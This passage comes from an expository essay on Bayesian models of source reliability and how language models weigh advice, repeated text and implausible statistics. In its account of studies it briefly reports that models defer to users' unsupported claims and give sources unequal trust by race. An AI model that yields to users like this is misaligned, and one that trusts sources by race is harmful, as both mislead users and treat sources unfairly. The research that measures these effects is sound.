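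The formula holds only for questions with two possible answers. Suppose there were ten piers, and a source that is right 90% of the time spread its mistakes evenly over the wrong ones. It would name pier 5 once in every 90 reports when the answer was another pier. Its likelihood ratio would then be 81, which is enough to raise the probability of H from 0.1 to 0.9.

The best way to find r is to compare a source's past reports with what turned out to be true. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) gives the example of a new pregnancy test, which its makers can try on many women to count the correct results and the false alarms. But a jury usually hears a witness in only one case, and most readers know nothing about an online stranger's record. Jurors and readers can assume some fixed accuracy, or they can judge the source partly by how plausible its claim is.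 *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the two most prominent Bayesian models of the second strategy.

### A source that may be guessing

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the simpler of the two models in 2003. In it, a reliable source always tells the truth, and an unreliable source asserts H with probability a whether or not H is true. The listener starts with a probability ρ that the source is reliable and a probability h that H is true. The model treats the source's reliability and the truth of H as independent, since the ferry's pier doesn't affect whether the source is reliable.

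If H is true, the source may assert it because it is reliable or by luck, with a total probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)a. If H is false, only an unreliable source would assert it, with probability (1 − ρ)a. Bayes's rule then gives:

P(H | report) = h(ρ + (1 − ρ)a) / (ρh + (1 − ρ)a)

P(reliable | report) = ρh / (ρh + (1 − ρ)a)

The denominator in both is the total probability of the report. In the ferry example, let h = 0.1, ρ = 0.8 and a = 0.5, and imagine 1,000 such cases:

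| Ferry | Source | Cases | Reports of "pier 5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pier 5 | Reliable | 80 | 80 |
| Pier 5 | Unreliable | 20 | 10 |
| Pier 2 | Reliable | 720 | 0 |
| Pier 2 | Unreliable | 180 | 90 |

Of the 180 reports, 90 are true and 80 come from a reliable source. The listener's belief in H should therefore rise from 0.1 to 0.5, while its trust in the source should fall from 0.8 to 0.44. Trust falls because a reliable source names pier 5 only when the ferry is there, which happens one time in ten, while an unreliable source names it half the time. In general, trust falls when h is less than a and rises when h is greater.

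The value of *a* therefore matters, and it is easy to overlook. If an unreliable source would name pier 5 only 10% of the time, perhaps because it picks one of ten piers at random, the same report raises the probability of H to 0.82 and leaves trust in the source at 0.8. A specific claim deserves more belief than a vague one if a guesser would be unlikely to make it.

The model also determines how the probability of H should change when the listener learns more. If the listener learns that the source was guessing, the probability of H returns to 0.1, as Weisberg wanted in the case of the page whose author turns out to be joking. If the harbour office confirms that the ferry has moved, trust in the source rises to 0.89. The report can be treated as virtual evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, so the ticket office example needs no separate treatment.

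A source that never errs unless it is guessing is an idealisation. This doesn't matter for a single report, because a listener who gives such a source a probability of 0.8 of being reliable responds exactly as it would to a source that is right 90% of the time. Over several reports, the listener's responses to the two sources can differ. If the idealised source says "pier 5" and later "pier 2", it can't be perfectly reliable, so the listener must conclude that it was guessing both times and return the probability of H to 0.1. That conclusion is too harsh for a harbour office that posts a notice and then corrects it.

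### What the next claim is worth

Suppose the same source then says that the last bus now leaves at midnight, a claim unrelated to the ferry that also has a prior of 0.1. With trust at 0.44, this report has a likelihood ratio of 2.6 instead of 9, and belief in the midnight bus rises to only 0.22. Trust in the source falls again, to 0.14.

The listener should now also lower the probability of H, the ferry claim, from 0.5 to 0.22, the same as for the bus claim, because two surprising claims make it more likely that the source was guessing from the start. A listener who lowered its trust in the source but didn't revise H would give 0.5 to whichever claim it heard first and 0.22 to the other, although the two have equal support.

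Merdes and colleagues call the correct method global because it calculates everything from the original priors and all the reports together. The local method uses the latest belief and the latest trust as new priors for each report. After a report, H is much more probable if the source is reliable than if it isn't, but the local method leaves out this connection, so its answers can depend on the order of the reports.

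They see two drawbacks in the global method. The first is that people would have to remember every report they had ever received from a source, which is unrealistic. A language model can do this more easily, at least within one conversation, because the earlier reports are usually still in its prompt. The second is that revised trust is redundant, since the original ρ and the reports already determine the final beliefs. This objection seems overstated for claims on unrelated matters. In the bus example, the revised trust of 0.44 is exactly what the listener needs to get from 0.1 to 0.22.

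### Independent, related and copied reports

If a second source with the same values of ρ and a independently names pier 5, the probability of H rises to 0.9, as it would with any two independent reports of this strength. The second report also restores trust in the first source to 0.8, because the first report no longer looks like a lucky or careless guess. A report copied from the first would change neither value.

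Many real cases fall in between, as the table shows. In the second row, the two sources had the same training, so either both are reliable or neither is, but if they are unreliable they still guess independently. In the third row, the second source copies the first source half the time and otherwise makes its own enquiries.

| Second source | Likelihood ratio of its report | H after both reports |
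|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9 | 0.90 |
| Shares the first source's reliability | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| Copies the first half the time | 1.7 | 0.63 |
| Always copies the first | 1 | 0.50 |

If there is an even chance that the second report was copied from the first, it carries only a quarter of the log-odds weight it would have if it were independent. This is hard to apply to the web, because pages often omit where they got a claim and the theory gives no method for estimating the probability of copying. A model that assumes independence will assign the claim a probability of 0.9 on evidence that may justify only 0.5, and one that assumes copying will give no weight to real corroboration.

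People's judgements broadly fit these models. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, asked 100 people how likely the UK stock market was to crash within six months and how reliable economists were. The average answers were 0.29 and 0.64. When an economist then predicted a crash with complete certainty, belief in the crash rose and trust in that economist fell. After two more economists agreed, trust in all three was about 0.62 and belief in the crash was 0.65.

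The participants then learned that the three economists had studied at the same school and used the same models. When the school had a bad reputation, belief fell to 0.32 and trust to 0.34. When it had an excellent one, belief fell to 0.55 and trust to 0.56. The excellent school better tests whether people discount related sources, because a bad reputation is a reason to distrust even a single economist. The fall to 0.55 is in the right direction, but we can't tell whether it is the right size, because Madsen and colleagues did not ask how often an unreliable economist would predict a crash.

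### Sources that are worse than chance

The least reliable source in the Bovens–Hartmann model is one that guesses. A consistent liar is different, because a listener who recognises one can learn the truth by believing the opposite. The philosophers Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere allow for this by letting a source's accuracy x be anything from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). The listener spreads its probability over these values. If m is the average accuracy it expects, then after a report of H:

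P(H | report) = mh / (mh + (1 − m)(1 − h))

new weight of x = old weight of x × (xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)) / (mh + (1 − m)(1 − h))

The first formula is the rule for a source of known accuracy, with m in place of r. The second gives more weight to high accuracies if the listener already found the claim likely, and to low accuracies if the listener found it unlikely.

Suppose the listener starts with weights that rise in proportion to x, which makes m two-thirds. The source then makes three surprising claims on unrelated matters, each with a prior of 0.1. The first claim's probability rises to 0.18, and m falls to 0.55. The second claim's probability rises to only 0.12, and m falls to 0.45. Since m is now below one half, hearing the third claim lowers its probability from 0.1 to 0.08.

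In the Bovens–Hartmann model, the third claim would still have raised belief a little. Which answer is better depends on how common liars are. Merdes and colleagues note that if liars are rare, a listener may hold more accurate beliefs by assuming in advance that no source is one, because the listener then never mistakes an honest source for a liar. A language model that reads news from after its training has a particular reason to be cautious about judging sources to be liars, since it may assign a low probability to every accurate report of recent events.

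Some sources that seem to be worse than chance are biased. Young and de-Wit (2025), in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, describe a politician who has repeatedly defended their party's disastrous policies. If the party then introduces a successful policy, a listener who knows only that the politician is usually wrong would expect them to call it a failure, but anyone who knows politicians would expect them to praise it because it is their party's. Young and de-Wit therefore separate bias from expertise. A biased source says whatever suits its side, an impartial expert tells the truth, and an impartial non-expert guesses.

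The same separation can be applied to the ferry example. Suppose there is an even chance that the owner of a café at pier 5 is biased and always says "pier 5". If she isn't biased, she is right 90% of the time. She then says "pier 5" with probability 0.95 if H is true and 0.55 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.7, so the probability of H rises only from 0.1 to 0.16. But if she says "pier 2", against her own interest, she can't be biased, and her report counts as much as one from any other source with 90% accuracy. No single number for her reliability could give both results. In two experiments, Young and de‐Wit found that their model predicted how people revised their beliefs about a claim and about its source's bias and expertise.

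### Do people judge a source by its claims?

The two older models both imply that a reliable source should raise belief in a claim, that an expected claim should raise trust in its source, and that an unexpected claim should lower that trust. Their predictions about people differ because only Olsson and Angere's model allows an unreliable source to lower belief in what it asserts.

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested these predictions with short scenarios. Some participants rated from 0 to 10 how convincing they found a claim, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. They rated it again after reading that it came from Michael, who was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Other participants rated Michael's reliability before and after reading his claim, which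 was either the one about valium or the more expected advice to drink plenty. The first sample came largely from Lund University's mailing lists (99 people rated claims and 131 rated sources), and the second from an online job site (79 rated claims and 79 rated sources).

| Average change on the 0–10 scale | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim, reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
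| Belief in the claim, unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Trust in the source, expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in the source, unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

Three of the four effects appeared clearly in both samples. The fourth, the loss of trust after unexpected claims, was too small in the second sample to distinguish from no change.

Collins and colleagues take the fall in belief after a report from an unreliable source as support for Olsson and Angere, but there is another possible explanation. Participants first saw the claim without a source, in a university survey, and may have found it more believable because it appeared there. Learning that it came from a drug addict would remove that reason to believe it, so belief would fall even if they thought addicts merely guess. An experiment that first attributed the claim to a coin toss could distinguish between these explanations.

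A third experiment tested 416 people without mentioning reliability to them. A speaker named Michael first told someone else something expected or unexpected. He then made a second claim to the participant, such as that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks and strokes. Participants found the second claim 0.64 points more convincing when the first had been expected. Another group heard only the second claim, but its ratings weren't different enough from those of the other two groups to show whether expected claims raise trust or unexpected ones lower it. Still, people used the first claim to judge the second without being prompted, as both models require.

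### Can judging sources by agreement entrench error?

Two readers each give a source a probability of 0.8 of being reliable, but one gives H a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. When the source says "pier 5", the first reader's trust rises to 0.88 and the second's falls to 0.44. If the ferry has moved, the second reader now distrusts a source that was right, and will learn less from it next time.

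This does not yet make their opinions about the ferry diverge. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, the report has a likelihood ratio of 9 for both readers, because the ratio depends on ρ and a but not on h. Opinions can diverge when sources disagree. Suppose two readers start at 0.5 on H, and one source says "pier 5" while another says "pier 2". A reader who gives the first source a reliability of 0.8 and the second 0.2 moves to 0.86. A reader who reverses these values moves to 0.14. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning or treated the evidence unfairly, but an earlier disagreement may be the only reason they trust different sources.

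Hahn and colleagues tested the strategy in simulated networks of 30, 60 and 90 agents that tried to find out whether a claim was true. All the agents began with a credence of 0.5 in the claim and received signals from the world that were right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time. Some revised their trust by Olsson's method, while others always assumed an accuracy of 66%. Revising trust made surprisingly little difference to how accurate the agents' beliefs became, but it did polarise groups, leaving at least one agent with a credence above 0.999 and another below 0.001. It did so even when the agents never communicated, whereas groups with fixed trust did not polarise at all without communication. Communication alone also polarised groups, and combining it with revised trust polarised them more, especially in large networks.

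Accuracy was these agents' only goal, so wishful thinking can't explain the result. A related simulation in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) suggests a mechanism. In some runs, groups of 50 agents split into stable camps. Once an agent's trust in the other camp fell below one half, the agent treated that camp's reports as evidence for its own view.

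The simulations are stronger evidence against the local shortcut than against Bayesian models of sources in general. The agents updated on one report at a time and treated their neighbours as independent, even though those neighbours were talking to each other. Correct updating would remove both errors, but the two readers at 0.86 and 0.14 would still disagree because they started out trusting different sources.

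Asher and Hunter (2021) prove in *Interpretive Blindness* that trust and belief can reinforce each other until a reader disregards all other evidence. In their example, the reader initially gives a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that a body of testimony, such as one outlet's coverage, is trustworthy. Each instalment is four times as probable on this hypothesis as on its rival, so the reader's confidence in it rises to 0.86 after the first instalment, 0.96 after the second and 0.99 after the third. A reader who also assumes that whatever the outlet leaves out is probably false will eventually give almost no probability to facts that only other sources report. Consulting rules for judging sources may not help, because skilful authors can answer every objection to their credibility.

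The result holds even if later instalments only repeat earlier ones. But repeats bring the reader to 0.99 only if the reader counts each one as new evidence, which is the same mistake as in Garber's jellybean case. The proof is therefore a good warning for a model that reads twenty pages from one outlet, but a weaker objection if the model recognises repetition.

### Where does the initial trust come from?

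In source-reliability models, how far to believe a report depends on how far to trust its source, so the listener needs a prior for the source's reliability before the first report arrives. Evidence does not always correct a bad prior. Suppose a ferry is at either pier 5 or pier 2, and the listener starts at 0.5 on H, the hypothesis that it is at pier 5. The source is either always right, with probability 2/3, or always wrong. After one report of "pier 5", the probability of H is 2/3. It is still 2/3 after a hundred more, because a source that is always right when the ferry is at pier 5 produces exactly the same reports as a source that is always wrong when the ferry is at pier 2.

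Merdes and colleagues found the same problem in simulations where an agent received ten reports from one source. Agents that initially expected the source to be right two-thirds of the time and revised that estimate were about as accurate as agents that never revised it, and neither group coped with a source that usually lied. Starting from complete neutrality doesn't solve the problem in Olsson's model, because if m is 0.5, every report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the listener learns nothing about H.

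The usual defence of some initial trust is that people would not bother to communicate unless others were right more often than wrong. This argument supports modest default trust in ordinary human testimony, but much less trust in a page that someone wrote to mislead a language model. Developers could instead try to teach a model which kinds of source to trust, for instance by training it on where reports come from.

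Knowledge of the subject helps somewhat. Merdes and colleagues told the agents how often claims of the relevant kind were true. Agents using Olsson's method then estimated the source's accuracy much better if such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false. Their beliefs about the claims improved less. With very accurate sources, they did worse than agents whose trust in the source was fixed, because they relied so heavily on their expectations that they almost ignored the reports.

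A track record is a better basis for trust, because a single surprising claim then does little to lower it. Suppose a model starts with the same weights as before, checks ten of a source's claims against facts it is sure of, and finds nine correct. Its trust in the source, meaning the accuracy it expects, should then be 0.85. If the source makes a new claim with a prior of 0.1, the claim's probability rises to 0.38 and trust falls only to 0.81. Without the record, the claim's probability would have risen only to 0.18, and trust would have fallen from 0.67 to 0.55.

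This method is only as good as the facts the model checks the source against. Von Sydow and colleagues point out that it strictly requires outcomes known with certainty, which raises the question of how anyone becomes certain of them. Medical testers can treat a birth as proof that a woman was pregnant, but a language model often has only its own memory to check against. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered fewer than half of Pham and Tran's questions correctly from memory, so it would judge an accurate source to be wrong on most of them.

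## Do models weigh a source by its reliability?

An experimenter can avoid the problem of initial trust by telling the AI how often a source is right. If a question has two possible answers, the experimenter can then use the source-reliability models to calculate exactly how much the source's report should change the AI's confidence in each answer.

### Advice with a stated accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, ran this test with questions about the latitude of cities. The open model Gemma 3 12B chose between two answers, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt described an adviser, another language model whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer, chose the other one, or had its answer withheld. The experimenters invented the adviser,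 so they could pair any advice with any accuracy.

The second prompt also either included Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". A language model keeps no record of its earlier answers outside the prompt, so hiding the answer removed it completely, which is impossible with people. The experimenters still had Gemma's original confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities of the two answer tokens and rescaled to match how often the model was right. They used this confidence as the prior and calculated the ideal update with Bayes's rule.

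Gemma changed its answer more often when the opposing adviser was more accurate, as it should. But it changed its answer less often when its first answer was visible (13.1% of trials) than when it was hidden (32.5%). Under opposing advice, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. When the adviser's answer was withheld, Gemma's average confidence was 0.21 too high if its own answer was visible and almost exactly right if it was hidden.

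Seeing its own earlier answer should have made little difference to Gemma, because the answer came from knowledge the model still had. Gemma was not simply copying the answer it saw, because in a task where it had to pick the even number, it changed a wrong answer planted by the experimenters 74.5% of the time but its own visible answer only 8.8% of the time. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, the effect disappeared. So Gemma seems to have treated its own earlier answer as extra evidence.

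Gemma 3 12B also gave opposing advice too much weight. Kumaran and colleagues divided each change in confidence by the ideal change. When the first answer was hidden, the ratio was 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.095 for supporting advice. If a model is 90% confident and an adviser with 80% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 69%, but a fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 36%. The ratios for opposing and supporting advice were 3.40 and 1.26 for Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o. When Gemma 3 12B was shown its first answer, it still overweighted opposing advice by a factor of 2.0, after the researchers corrected for the boost from seeing that answer.

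Part of the difference between opposing and supporting advice comes from measuring updates in probabilities, since a confident model has little room to become more confident. If a model starts at 75% and mistakes an adviser who is right 80% of the time for one who is right 95% of the time, it would move 1.9 times as far as it should when the adviser disagrees, but only 1.3 times as far as it should when the adviser agrees.

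Looking at when Gemma switched answers avoids this problem. An ideal reasoner should switch only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. The table shows the confidence at which Gemma, with its first answer hidden, switched half the time, and the likelihood ratio this implies.

| Stated accuracy | Correct likelihood ratio | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time | Implied likelihood ratio |
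|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.77 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.92 | 11.5 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.96 | 24 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way question is no better than a coin toss, but its disagreement was enough to change Gemma's answers at confidence levels up to 77%.

The two errors can offset each other, which makes both hard to notice. When Gemma's earlier answer was visible and the adviser disagreed, its final confidence was only 0.09 above the ideal on average, and 0.01 above for the 27B version. Ordinary conversations keep the earlier answer visible, so an experimenter who tested only that case might conclude that Gemma models weigh advice almost perfectly. GPT-4o's final confidence was still 0.25 below the ideal. All these models are now old.

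### Users, experts and tools

Shapira and colleagues tested four newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. They took hard multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had rated most plausible. When the prompt stated the source's accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%, the models followed the source more often as the stated accuracy rose.

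The source-reliability models predict this trend. They also allow some movement toward a source with 20% accuracy, because these questions have up to ten options. As in the ten-piers calculation, such a source has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 on a ten-option question if it spreads its mistakes evenly. Real mistakes cluster on plausible options, which would make the ratio smaller here. The experiment measured how often the AI models switched but didn't compare this with their initial confidence, so it doesn't show whether they moved by the right amount.

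The models also followed experts, textbooks and lookup tools far more often than they followed users, which is sensible. Two other results are harder to justify. An unsupported claim was more persuasive from the user than from a friend or another third party, although nothing in the prompt suggested that the user knew more. Most models also followed a user's report of a lookup result nearly as often as they followed the tool's own output, although a user can misread or invent a result.

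When a user and an outside source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the one from the more credible outside source. Sycophancy doesn't seem to explain much of the deference to users. Users' false claims had about the same effect when the prompt said that only a private grader would see the answer, and separate checks showed that the models understood this instruction.

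Models that resist users also tend to resist better sources. In a further comparison, the model had first answered half the questions wrongly, and on these the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from sources described as trustworthy, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. A test of deference to users alone would strongly favour Opus 5, even though it also rejected most suggestions from experts, references and tools, including many that would have corrected its mistakes.

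Shapira and colleagues tested whether the two behaviours share a mechanism by removing 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of two small open models. They chose the weights that contributed most to giving in to users and kept those that mattered for ordinary answers. The models' general abilities changed little. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it named, before and after this pruning.

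| Model and claim | User, before | User, after | Reliable source, before | Reliable source, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, correct claim | 5.91 | 2.95 | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, false claim | 5.59 | 3.63 | 6.49 | 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correct claim | 19.06 | 13.29 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, false claim | 16.37 | 9.42 | 24.97 | 15.91 |

Pruning weakened useful corrections as well as sycophancy. It also made Llama worse at distinguishing between sources. Before pruning, false claims from a reliable source moved Llama 0.90 further than false claims from a user, but after pruning the difference was only 0.25. For correct claims, the difference was small before pruning and disappeared afterwards. Qwen kept most of its ability to distinguish between the two sources. Raw token probabilities are often too extreme, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to how much weight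 the models gave each claim as evidence.

When Shapira and colleagues selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched their original selection. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The two behaviours therefore rely on only some of the same weights.

### When nobody states the accuracy

On the web, a model has to judge a source's reliability for itself. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. Each model then read a figure attributed to a named news outlet and answered again. The figure was either correct or a third, half, twice or three times the true value. The 132 outlets varied in popularity and in reliability, which was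 measured by a composite of existing ratings.

The 13 models updated more for the more reliable of two outlets 51% to 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a model that ignored the outlet's name. Across all trials, the size of an update correlated at 0.07 with the outlet's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. Larger and newer models did no better, though the newest tested was GPT-5.

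The source-reliability models might not predict a large difference here, because the ratings describe an outlet's journalism in general, and even a poor outlet can copy a statistic correctly. A model that is sure of the right answer should also barely change its belief, whichever outlet contradicts it.

Another result is better evidence of a real failure. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each outlet before updating, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with the composite. The size of the models' updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.09 with the composite. So the ratings contained some information about which outlets were reliable, but the models used it imperfectly even after writing it down. Ashkinaze and colleagues compare the 0.46 with a ceiling of 1, which is too strict, because a correct update also depends on the model's prior and on how plausible the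 figure is.

Prompting the models to weight each update by the source's reliability also improved this correlation, but made them abandon correct answers more often.

A model may not apply a stated reliability equally to all sources. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a model read reports from sources with a stated reliability of 0.8. Across all sessions, it treated sources described as white as having a reliability of 0.78 and those described as Black as having 0.69. When it used the reports, it gave Black sources a slightly higher reliability than white sources (0.85 against 0.81). But it disregarded reports from Black sources much more often, which is equivalent to giving those sources a reliability of 0.5. An experimenter who examined only the reports the model used would have found the opposite bias.

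### Repetition as evidence

A report that only repeats an earlier one has a likelihood ratio of 1. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether models treat such repetition as adding no evidence in *Whose Facts Win?*. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. They attributed each table to an invented source.

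When each side had one table, the models generally favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, much as the models tested by Ashkinaze and colleagues responded to popularity.

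Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against two identical social media tables, and compared the models' preferences with their preferences when each side had one table.

| Social media side | Average change in preference (percentage points) | What the source-reliability models imply |
|---|---|---|
| One user, table printed twice | 30.0 | No change |
| Two users, one table each | 33.9 | A shift toward the users, if they are independent |
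| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 | The same shift as with separate tables |

Printing the same user's table twice made every model favour it over the government's. Adding a second user made little difference unless the table also appeared again. The models responded mostly to the amount of text, when they should have responded to the number of independent sources.

Instructing models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original preference. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B to answer the same way with and without repetition, and adding a prompt about credibility, worked better. In the comparison between government and unattributed information, this combination reduced the effect of repetition by 79%, but also weakened the original preference for the government by about a quarter.

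The models' stated opinions of sources did not reliably predict which source they would favour. When Schuster and colleagues asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the answer significantly contradicted the model's choices between conflicting tables in 38 of 195 comparisons.

### Impossible statistics

A source can also gain influence by sounding rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models workplace message threads in which four sources estimated a quantity, such as a company's customer retention rate. In one thread, the consensus was about 82%, but an analyst reported 49% with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. For a sample of 2,400 customers, that interval should be about 4 percentage points wide, so the reported one is impossible.

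Their Source Preference Index measures how far the model's estimate moves from the others toward this one source:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (source's figure − average of the other sources)

An index of 0 means the model follows the others, and 1 means it adopts the source's figure. In the example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the interval was suspiciously narrow, then gave an estimate of 52% to 55%, which gives an index between 0.82 and 0.91.

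When a lone dissenter described a sensible method, adding impossible statistics increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones. In the source-reliability models, a statement that a competent source would almost never make should instead lower trust in that source and therefore belief in its claim. However, a source that described its method in jargon from the wrong field had hardly more influence than one that made a bare assertion.

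When the models reviewed the analyst's claim by itself, they identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the threads, the five models with visible reasoning questioned the interval in 12% to 29% of cases, and roughly half to three-quarters of the time they endorsed the source anyway. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the models were reviewing statistics in the first task and making an estimate in the second. They were also much worse at spotting a subtler error in a marketing example, even when they reviewed it by itself.

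The effect of presentation also depended on how many other sources agreed with the analyst. The words describing a method had a strong influence in the models' early layers, and agreement among the sources weakened that influence in later layers. A Bayesian reasoner must also count agreement, but only after asking whether the sources are independent.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that no prompt made the models selectively sceptical, even one that listed the exact checks to perform. That seems too harsh, because with this checklist two models lost much more trust in impossible statistics than in valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5's index fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones, while GPT-5.4's fell by 0.22 and 0.04 respectively. However, the checklist made two of the other models trust the impossible statistics slightly more.

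### How far does a track record carry?

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) gave six models a source's complete record. In an invented village, one forecaster had been right about the river level in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10 of 20. A Bayesian with no initial view of their accuracy should expect them to be right 86% and 50% of the time. If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, a new forecast should be about 36 percentage points more credible from the first forecaster than from the second. The gap in the models' answers ranged from 15.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 41.1 for Qwen3.5-27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to the Bayesian value, with 37.8.

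The models then judged explanations of village events, such as whether a summer fever came from goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. In five of the six models, the better record added 18 to 30 points to the credibility of natural explanations but at most 6 to that of spiritual ones. Low priors alone don't explain the gap, because the record, if applied in full, would raise a claim from 5% to about 25%.

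The models may have judged a record of forecasting rivers to be irrelevant to spirits. That would be reasonable, since source-reliability models allow a source's accuracy to vary by subject. When the prompt described a world where spirits exist, the spiritual explanations started with much higher probabilities. Three models still gave the record far more weight for natural explanations than for spiritual ones, but for Qwen the difference disappeared.

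Guan also found that models rate a statement as more credible when its vocabulary fits the speaker. People in 24 countries rated meaningless New Age statements as more credible from a physicist than from a spiritual leader, but the models rated them as more credible from the spiritual leader in 10 of 12 comparisons. When Guan rewrote the statements in the language of physics, keeping them just as meaningless, the models rated the physicist as more credible in 10 of 12.

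The same study comes closest to testing whether a model's trust in a source falls after an implausible claim, as it should under the Bovens–Hartmann model. The better forecaster attributed his success to reading a marked post in the water in one version and to a river spirit in another. His record was the same in both, but crediting the spirit reduced his advantage on natural explanations in all six models, by about 5 to 18 points. For Sonnet 4.5, the advantage fell from 22.9 to 7.9 points.

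The fall is in the predicted direction, but it may have a different cause. The forecaster's account of his method is evidence about his competence, so the models could have given him less weight because he had no method anyone could check. Haiku 4.5 and Qwen reduced his advantage at least as much when he credited an "intuitive sense" of the river, which involves nothing supernatural. In the other three models that had applied his record to natural causes, his advantage fell more when he credited the spirit than when he credited intuition.

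Pradhan and Goley's results suggest that implausible content doesn't always reduce trust. When they asked which of the four sources was most credible, the models chose the one with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, but only 7% to 36% of the time when it made a bare claim. A more direct test would adapt the experiment in which people heard Michael make one claim and then judged another. The source would first say something implausible on one subject, and the experimenter would then measure how much the model changes its belief in response to the source's next claim, on a different subject.

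## Where do the three standards disagree, and can they be combined?

A source-reliability model gives the new probability of the claim a source makes, Jeffrey's rule updates the probabilities of other claims accordingly, and AGM governs what a reasoner believes outright. A model could use all three on the same report if it had a rule for turning probabilities into beliefs. The simplest is the Lockean thesis, named by the philosopher Richard Foley, under which a model believes a claim if and only if its probability is at least some threshold t. The threshold must be above one half, or the model could believe both a claim and its negation.

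### From a report to a belief

Suppose the threshold is 0.85, and two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, say that the ferry leaves from pier 5. After each report, the model works out H, uses Jeffrey's rule to get K, and checks which claims have reached 0.85. The last column shows plain AGM revision with the ranking of worlds used earlier.

| Reports | H (ferry at pier 5) | K (office at pier 5) | Beliefs with a threshold of 0.85 | Beliefs under plain AGM |
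|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.125 | Ferry at pier 2, office not at pier 5 | The same |
| One | 0.50 | 0.425 | Office at pier 5 if and only if the ferry is | Ferry and office both at pier 5 |
| Two | 0.90 | 0.725 | Ferry at pier 5 | Ferry and office both at pier 5 |

After one report, the combined procedure gives the model the same beliefs as two-level revision. The model still believes that the office and the ferry go together, because that belief has a probability of 0.875. The prior and the source's reliability determine that "pier 5" is a half-credible sentence, so nobody has to decide this beforehand. Plain AGM, by contrast, accepts H immediately.

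The model has to keep its probabilities after it has worked out its beliefs. If it stored only "undecided about the pier", it could not tell a claim with probability 0.5 from one with probability 0.2, and it would have no definite probability to update when the second report arrived.

AGM and the threshold model also disagree about the second report. Just before it arrives, "pier 5" is compatible with everything the model believes, so AGM's vacuity postulate requires the model to keep its belief that the office and the ferry are at the same pier, add "pier 5", and conclude that the office is there too. But the report lowers the probability that they are at the same pier from 0.875 to 0.815, so the threshold model drops that belief and forms no belief about where the office is.

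### Can compatible evidence remove a belief?

Shear and Fitelson (2018), in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, use an urn example to isolate this conflict. The urn holds four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square, and someone draws an object at random. Let A be "it is not the red square" and E be "it is red". The probabilities are 0.2 for A and E together, 0.7 for A without E, and 0.1 for E without A. With a belief threshold of 0.85, a reasoner believes A, which has probability 0.9, and has no belief about the colour.

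The reasoner then learns E. Two of the three red objects are circles, so the probability of A falls to 0.67 and the reasoner should give A up. AGM instead requires the reasoner to keep A, because E is compatible with it, and to conclude that the object is a red circle.

The probabilistic answer seems better here. The reasoner believed A mainly because seven of the ten objects are black, and learning that this one is red removes that reason. A defender of AGM could reply that a probability of 0.9 is too low for belief. If only certainties count as beliefs, the conflict disappears, and Gärdenfors proved that conditioning then satisfies the AGM postulates. But a model with that standard would believe hardly anything it read. Any evidence it could condition on would be compatible with its beliefs, so it would never face the contradictions that AGM revision is meant to resolve.

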